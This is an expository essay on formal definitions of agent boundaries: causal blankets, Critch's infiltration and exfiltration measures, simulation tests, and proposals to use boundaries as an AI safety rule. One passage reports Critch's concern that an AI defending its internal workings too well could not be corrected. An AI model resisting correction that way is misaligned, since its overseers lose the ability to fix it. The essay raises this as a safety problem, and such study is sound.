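Rosas and colleagues propose a replacement that they call a causal blanket. They begin with two interacting processes, $X$ for the agent and $Y$ for its environment, and look for the blanket in the data. Two pasts of $X$ go into the same group if they lead to the same predictions about the next state of $Y$, whatever the past of $Y$ has been:

$$x_{\le t}\equiv x'_{\le t}\quad\text{if}\quad p(y_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},y_{\le t})=p(y_{t+1}\mid x'_{\le t},y_{\le t})\ \text{ for all } y_{\le t},\,y_{t+1}.$$

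To get the active variable, we group the pasts of $X$ by what they predict about $Y$. The variable's value is the group that contains the actual past. Grouping the pasts of $Y$ by what they predict about $X$ gives the sensory variable, and the two variables together are the causal blanket. For example, if a thermostat has logged every temperature for ten years but affects the room only by switching the heating on or off, its active variable has just two values, however long the log is.

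The causal blanket is close to Critch's definition. Let $X$ consist of $V$ and $A$, and let $Y$ consist of $P$ and $E$. If infiltration and exfiltration are zero, $A$ carries everything in the past of $X$ that helps to predict $Y$, and $P$ carries everything in the past of $Y$ that helps to predict $X$. The causal blanket is the smallest pair of variables that can do this, so one can always compute it from a perfect boundary in Critch's sense.

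The converse fails, because causal blankets take account of whole histories. Their measure of influence is transfer entropy,

$$\mathrm{TE}(Y\to X)_t=I(Y_{\le t};X_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t}),$$

the number of bits that the past of $Y$ adds about the next state of $X$ to someone who already knows the past of $X$. Infiltration assumes knowledge of the system's present state only. Suppose a resident posts a letter containing a number, forgets the number, and then hears a neighbour read it out through the wall. The number was in the household's past, so it adds nothing to the transfer entropy. It is missing from the household's present, so it counts as infiltration. For judging whether a wall leaks, infiltration seems the better measure, since the sound came through the wall either way.

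Rosas and colleagues prove that every process with two parts has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in labelling. Their proof doesn't assume that the process is in a steady state or is a Markov chain. So having a causal blanket isn't evidence of being an organism, since the left and right halves of a bowl of soup have one too.

They therefore measure how well the division into agent and environment suits the process, using

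$$I(X_{t+1};Y_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t},Y_{\le t}),$$

the information that the next states share beyond what both pasts explain. It may come from measuring too rarely or from behaviour that belongs to the two parts jointly. If there is a lot of it, they consider the process a poor fit for a loop of perception and action. If there is none, they conclude that the causal blanket separates the whole paths of $X$ and $Y$. Their proof multiplies probabilities back through an infinite past and so never has to mention a starting state, but the old bit shows that one still needs an assumption about it.

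In the shared-toss system this quantity is 1 bit, while infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. Critch's two measures can't detect a random event that changes both sides of a boundary at once. To cover that case he would need a third measure, $I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});(P_{t+1},E_{t+1})\mid V_t,A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$.

### A test on chemical spots

Until recently, most evidence about Friston's blankets came from theory or from very small simulated systems. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested the same-moment condition on something more like a population of organisms. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. One, the activator, makes more of itself by consuming the other, the substrate. With suitable settings, the activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate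 and die.

Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, where spots have a radius of about 20 points. He defined each spot's internal state as the average activator concentration in its core, its external state as the average in a ring 24 points wide just outside it, and its blanket as the net flow of each chemical across its edge. One long run produced 96,315 observations.

The blanket did not make the inside and outside independent. Their correlation was −0.24, and it was still −0.19 after Pearson allowed for the flow, which removed only 38 per cent of the shared variance. Three further sets of simulations, 2,500 runs in all, gave reductions of 38 to 40 per cent. Mutual information, which also detects non-linear dependence, rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats when he conditioned on the flow (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

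Pearson attributes the dependence to the effect seen with the stairwell lamp and its two switches. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations inside and outside, so if you know the flow, either concentration gives you information about the other. When he used the concentrations at the spot's edge instead, the dependence fell by only 19 per cent, to 0.061 nats.

A thicker blanket did separate the inside from the outside. Pearson conditioned on a band of the surrounding chemicals as well as the flow, and measured how much information the inside still shared with the region beyond the band. This fell from 0.173 nats with no band to 0.032 with a band 16 points wide, and to zero at 24 points, about one spot radius. But for disks of the same size placed where there was no spot, a 16-point band was enough. Short-range chemistry produces such blankets everywhere, so finding one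 is not evidence of an organism.

None of this tests Critch's conditions. Pearson compares the inside and the outside in the same snapshot, and he notes that a blanket may more naturally concern history. To estimate infiltration, one would need the spot's interior in the next snapshot and have to condition on its interior in the present one. Averages wouldn't be enough either, because Critch's variables describe the world completely, and details lost in averaging could look like a leak across the boundary.

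The empty disks suggest that infiltration and exfiltration alone might not distinguish a spot from an empty disk in a proper test. In a simulation where each grid point responds only to itself and its immediate neighbours at each step, a disk can be drawn anywhere with a rim two points thick, whose inner layer is $A$ and outer layer is $P$. No influence can jump over a layer in one step, so infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero, whether or not the disk contains a spot. Critch would have to tell the two apart by his remaining requirement, that a living system's decisions maintain its boundary.

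## Objections and attempts to apply the definition, 2022 to 2026

### Moving agents

Unlike the disks on Pearson's grid, animals move. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, argued that a Markov blanket can't mark the boundary of an agent whose movements depend on its surroundings. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

In a graph with one node for each small region of space at each moment, a blanket is a fixed set of nodes, and the choice of nodes can't depend on the values they turn out to have. Such a blanket can enclose something that lies still or moves at a predictable speed in a predictable direction. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary by Chris Lakin, gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump left or right, depending on what it senses. A blanket around the left landing place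 misses the grasshopper whenever it jumps right, and a blanket around both places always encloses some empty grass, so no fixed set of regions contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else. One could build a graph that has a node for the grasshopper wherever it goes, but whoever builds that graph has already found the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to identify it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. He argued that a blanket can be any random variable, not just a set of nodes, as long as knowing it makes the two sides independent. Such a variable can be computed from the whole state of the world, so "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the grasshopper is" would qualify. Demski accepted the point. He first marked the post as no longer endorsed, then changed the label to say that the argument fails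 if blankets can be "non-causal".

Another commenter noticed that Critch's definition had allowed for this all along. $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ can be any functions of the world state, provided that the rewriting is one-to-one. For example, let $L$ and $R$ be the contents of the two landing places and let $J$ be the grasshopper's location. Define $G$ as the contents of the place where the grasshopper is, and $O$ as the contents of the other place:

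$$(L,R,J)\;\longleftrightarrow\;(G,O,J),\qquad (G,O)=\begin{cases}(L,R)&\text{if }J=\text{left}\\(R,L)&\text{if }J=\text{right.}\end{cases}$$

Anyone who knows $G$, $O$ and $J$ can recover $L$ and $R$, so the rewriting loses no information. $G$ can supply the viscera and the boundary, while $O$ and $J$ go into the environment. The grasshopper's location is then a fact about its environment, and the grasshopper changes that location by using its legs.

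Wentworth still thought that the simplest version of the idea lacked something about where the agent is, since anyone who knew which function gave the blanket would presumably also know the agent's location. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone may know that skin temperature, the light falling on the skin and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. The example of the landing places supports Demski, because the formula for $G$ is the same whichever way the grasshopper jumps.

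Causation continued to bother Demski. He had aimed the post mainly at Critch, who needs the parts of a boundary to have causal meaning so that some can be inputs and others outputs. An arbitrary function of the world state may have no such meaning. Suppose $X$ is a coin in someone's pocket and $Y$ is a coin in the street. Critch's rules permit $E=Y$ and let $V$ record whether the two coins match, because $V$ and $E$ together determine $X$. But to change $E$ while holding $V$ fixed, someone would have to turn over both coins, and nobody in the street could turn over the one in the pocket.

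The commenter who defended Critch suggested a repair, which was to accept a high-level variable only if every intervention on it corresponds to an intervention on the underlying physical state with matching effects. That might separate the grasshopper's variables from the coins', but the discussion ended before anyone worked out the details.

### Choosing the histories

Even if a suitable factorisation exists, someone has to find it. In 2024 a LessWrong user called Dalcy proposed using neural networks to do this. One network would convert each world state into four vectors, for $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$, and a second would reconstruct the state from them. Training would penalise any mismatch between the original and reconstructed states, to keep the mapping one-to-one, and would also reduce estimates of infiltration and exfiltration. Another network would then learn the decision rule.

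Dalcy wanted to try this on cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a local rule. One grid would contain random debris, and the other would contain a disturbance-resistant glider, a pattern that travels across the grid. If the method worked, the grid with the glider would get lower scores. Dalcy also worried that the network might just exploit interactions between nearby cells, and suggested scrambling the grid with a complicated one-to-one map before showing it to the network.

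Dalcy then withdrew the proposal because infiltration and exfiltration depend on $\varphi$, the probability distribution over histories, which the experimenter has to choose in a simulation. Dalcy suspected that many arbitrary factorisations would score well if $\varphi$ covered only simple histories, such as those in which one glider crosses an otherwise empty grid from a random starting point.

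A standard inequality bears this out. With $H$ for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits,

$$I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)\;\le\;H(E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t)\;\le\;H(W_t).$$

If $\varphi$ contains sixteen equally likely histories of a deterministic automaton, $H(W_t)$ is at most 4 bits, so infiltration and exfiltration are each at most 4 bits at any step under every factorisation. If $\varphi$ contains only one history, $H(W_t)$ is zero and every factorisation has a perfect boundary.

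A $\varphi$ in which the glider meets bullets and other patterns would expose many of these accidental boundaries, but someone would have to decide which bullets to include and how many. It would also seem wrong to give much weight to starting states arranged so precisely that the whole world decays into noise. Dalcy allowed that the physical world may have one true $\varphi$ on which different observers could agree. That would suit Critch, who wanted boundaries that people can verify without sharing preferences, but it doesn't help anyone choose a distribution for a simulation.

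The measures have a simpler loophole, which no choice of $\varphi$ can close. Let $V$ and $A$ have one possible state each, so that $P$ and $E$ together describe the entire world. A variable with only one state shares no information with anything, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. Predicting that $V$ and $A$ will stay the same is always correct, so the description error is also zero. A network that only had to minimise infiltration and exfiltration could therefore do so by choosing this empty system.

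The definition could require $V$ to contain some minimum amount of information. This would exclude the empty system but not a rock, which *understanding agency through markov blankets* gives as an example of something that has a reasonably clear boundary but that nobody would sensibly call an agent.

### Testing by intervention

Dalcy concluded that $\varphi$ should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food. Someone who knows the mechanisms can also change them and watch how the system responds. For a method, Dalcy pointed to Google DeepMind's *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

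One example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It goes left or right, may slip because the floor is icy, and may find cheese at the end. The experimenters can change how slippery the floor is and how often the cheese is on each side. If the mouse's policy changes in response, that is evidence that it chooses its direction for a purpose.

A further intervention stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. The mouse then no longer adapts to the ice, so reaching a particular square was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is. The algorithm therefore labels the cheese as the mouse's goal and the choice of direction as its decision.

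This kind of test checks whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, which Critch's description error doesn't measure. The coins in the earlier example copy one another and would keep doing so whatever effect $A$ had on the environment, so they aren't agents by this definition. A cell that tried another way of patching its membrane when the first stopped working would be a much better candidate. Interventions also reveal a forbidden arrow from $E$ to $V$ that mutual information misses when the environment never changes, because an experimenter can turn $E$ over and see whether $V$ changes too.

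Interventions require variables to intervene on. The mouse diagram starts with a node for the mouse's decision, whereas Critch's factorisation is supposed to find the decision-maker. One suggestion in the discussion of Dalcy's proposal was to treat systems with strong boundaries as the candidates for agency. Interventions would then test those candidates. That seems more promising than using either method alone to both find and test them.

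It is less clear that anyone could do this outside a simulation. Lakin, who also wrote *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, hoped that an AI system might locate people's boundaries by causal discovery. He asked a member of the group behind the mouse example whether the technique could find agents in the real world, and later remembered the answer as roughly "yeah possibly".

### Finding agents in recorded data

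In December 2025 Gunnar Zarncke published code for unsupervised agent discovery, a related method that looks for agents in unlabelled recordings and doesn't intervene. It works as follows:

1. Discard variables that show too little activity.
2. Group the rest into clusters that share a lot of mutual information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak $\varepsilon$.
4. If the tests fail, reduce the number of clusters and try again.
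5. Sort each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal ones, and treat everything else as its environment.

In Critch's letters, the test in step 3 is

$$V_{t+1}\perp E_{t+1}\mid V_t,A_t,P_t .$$

Zarncke's test compares the system's next state with the next state outside it, whereas infiltration compares the system's next state with the present state outside. Two coin systems from the comparison with Friston show that these can disagree. The copied toss has 1 bit of infiltration but passes Zarncke's test, because the next toss is independent of the last one. The shared toss has no infiltration or exfiltration but fails the test. His results therefore don't directly test Critch's definition, but they show what happens when someone tries to turn a Markov blanket into a procedure.

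Zarncke ran the code on simulated agents, which were simple controllers sharing an environment. When agents interacted or drew on the same resources, the algorithm quickly merged them into one. He thought this made sense, since interacting agents aren't causally independent. But agents that affect each other only through their actions and perceptions needn't leak in Critch's sense. The merging may start in step 2, because interaction creates mutual information whether or not the interaction passes through a boundary.

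The algorithm also merged agents that behaved identically, such as several solar panels in different places that all responded to the sun in the same way. Under Critch's measures, a boundary around each panel and a boundary around all of them together are both perfect, because an exact copy of a panel in its environment adds no information about the panel's next state. Critch's definition therefore allows more than one answer here and has no rule for choosing among them.

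The method also needed many samples, even for simple agents, and it misclassified variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke altered the simulated agents to change state more often. The computation needed for the search grows combinatorially with the number of variables. An unrecorded cause can also put the boundary in the wrong place, and Zarncke worried about this for a language model that runs on many computers and depends on human operators. He said the method could not yet discover agents in real-world data.

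### Crossing a boundary and violating it

Several researchers hoped to turn boundaries into a safety rule for AI. In an early version of his post, Lakin's main hypothesis was that most, perhaps all, active harm from AI would forcefully violate the causal separation between people and their environment. Murder would violate a physical boundary, and mind control would violate an informational one. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines violations as "infiltration across human Markov blankets".

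This wording omits Critch's earlier distinction between crossing a boundary and violating it. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey. Alex opens up to exchange DNA in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule working, so Bailey can decide to open up too. DNA then crosses Bailey's boundary without Alex having violated it.

The distinction matters for people as well. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI system that protected everybody's skin without exception would stop the operation.

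Critch's formulas don't distinguish well between an entry that Bailey agreed to and one that Alex forced. By the KL result, no decision rule can have an error smaller than the infiltration. If Alex's DNA passes straight into Bailey's viscera, every rule for Bailey is wrong by at least the number of bits that infiltrated at that step, whether or not Bailey agreed. Critch could instead count the opening in Bailey's membrane as part of the passive boundary, so that the DNA arrives as a perception and infiltration is zero. But then an opening that Alex had forced could also count as passive boundary. Neither measure depends on whether Bailey's own rule opened the membrane, which is what matters here.

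In a December 2022 follow-up, Critch considered the limits of permission, using the example of an electrician whom a householder lets in to do repairs. The electrician may affect the house through the repairs but may not use the thermostat to send emails from the householder's account, even though the thermostat is electrical. Critch thought AI systems should accept similar limits on both their goals and their methods. He also pointed out that people can't correct an AI system that defends its internal workings too well, so such a system would need rules about when to open its boundary.

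Davidad wanted boundaries for Open Agency Architecture, his plan for making advanced AI safe. He aimed to use them to write formal rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He thought a full theory of "boundary protocols", covering consent as well as separation, would be better than what he had, but he didn't see how to work out the mathematics. He also thought Critch's single clock for the whole world was inadequate and preferred an ordering that records only which events can affect which.

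Vladimir Nesov raised a different difficulty in a comment on Lakin's post. Ruling out side channels doesn't help very much if the expected channels are enough for an attack. A con artist's letter, for example, arrives through the letterbox like any other. In the four-coin example without the leak, infiltration is zero, yet every value of $V$ is the result of $E$'s coin toss two steps earlier, so the environment completely determines the viscera.

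Nesov added that an attack may not need to send anything harmful. Someone trying to understand a malicious system may build a model of it so detailed that the model does the damage, much as a person might write a computer virus from clues and then run it. Against a superintelligent environment, he thought, the only safe choices might be to take no input for a very long time or to rely on the environment to be kind. As it stands, a ban on infiltration could prevent surgery but allow a con artist's letter. Lakin agreed with the objection about permitted channels and hoped that a later proposal would deal with it.

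### Respect for boundaries as a norm

Even a good definition would not explain why a powerful system should respect anyone's boundaries. Critch conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop protocols for respecting them. He bases this on the idea that boundaries are a Schelling point, game theorists' term for a solution that parties converge on because it stands out to all of them. A preference that can be stated in terms of mutual information and causation should be easier to agree on than a more personal one.

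Critch's real-world example is the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethics for research on human subjects. He treats science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and notes that respect for people's autonomy is among science's most firmly codified principles. The example shows that a powerful institution can adopt such a norm, but it is weak evidence about systems without people in them, because the people who run science have their own reasons to want protection from it.

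*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* tries to support the conjecture with repeated games. Someone selling a used computer gets a lower price if the buyer can read how pleased the seller is with an offer, which gives the seller a reason to protect private thoughts. In poker, some players pretend to call a bet without putting in the full amount, to see how the others react. If the table tolerates this, honest players leave for another table. The post likens the situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma and argues that groups that respect boundaries will outcompete those that don't.

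The poker argument explains why people might punish cheating, but it would work equally well for any rule that makes a game more pleasant, so it doesn't show that the rule has to concern boundaries, let alone Critch's version of them. It also depends on players being able to leave and on the others losing something when they go.

One reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* objected that boundaries are so useful for coordination that people come to treat them as goals and end up lonely, like drivers who never get out of their cars. The reader added that babies acquire boundaries gradually, that dying people gradually lose them, and that two people stuck in a tiny closet have to get along without any personal space. The reader thought Critch should have started with a particular situation and goal, then asked which boundaries suit them. That conflicts with Critch's use of boundaries in bargaining,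 where they have to be in place before the parties agree on anything.

The most serious doubt for AI safety concerns unequal power. In the discussion under Dalcy's proposal, a commenter accepted that boundaries might become a shared convention among agents that have to deal with one another. But such a convention wouldn't necessarily protect a party too weak to matter to the others. Protecting that party would require the powerful agents to care about others' autonomy for its own sake. The commenter thought a general definition might help teach an AI system that value, but doubted that a technical one would work for protecting humanity. The commenter compared the problem to machine translation, where nobody can write down what a good translation is and a system has to learn it.
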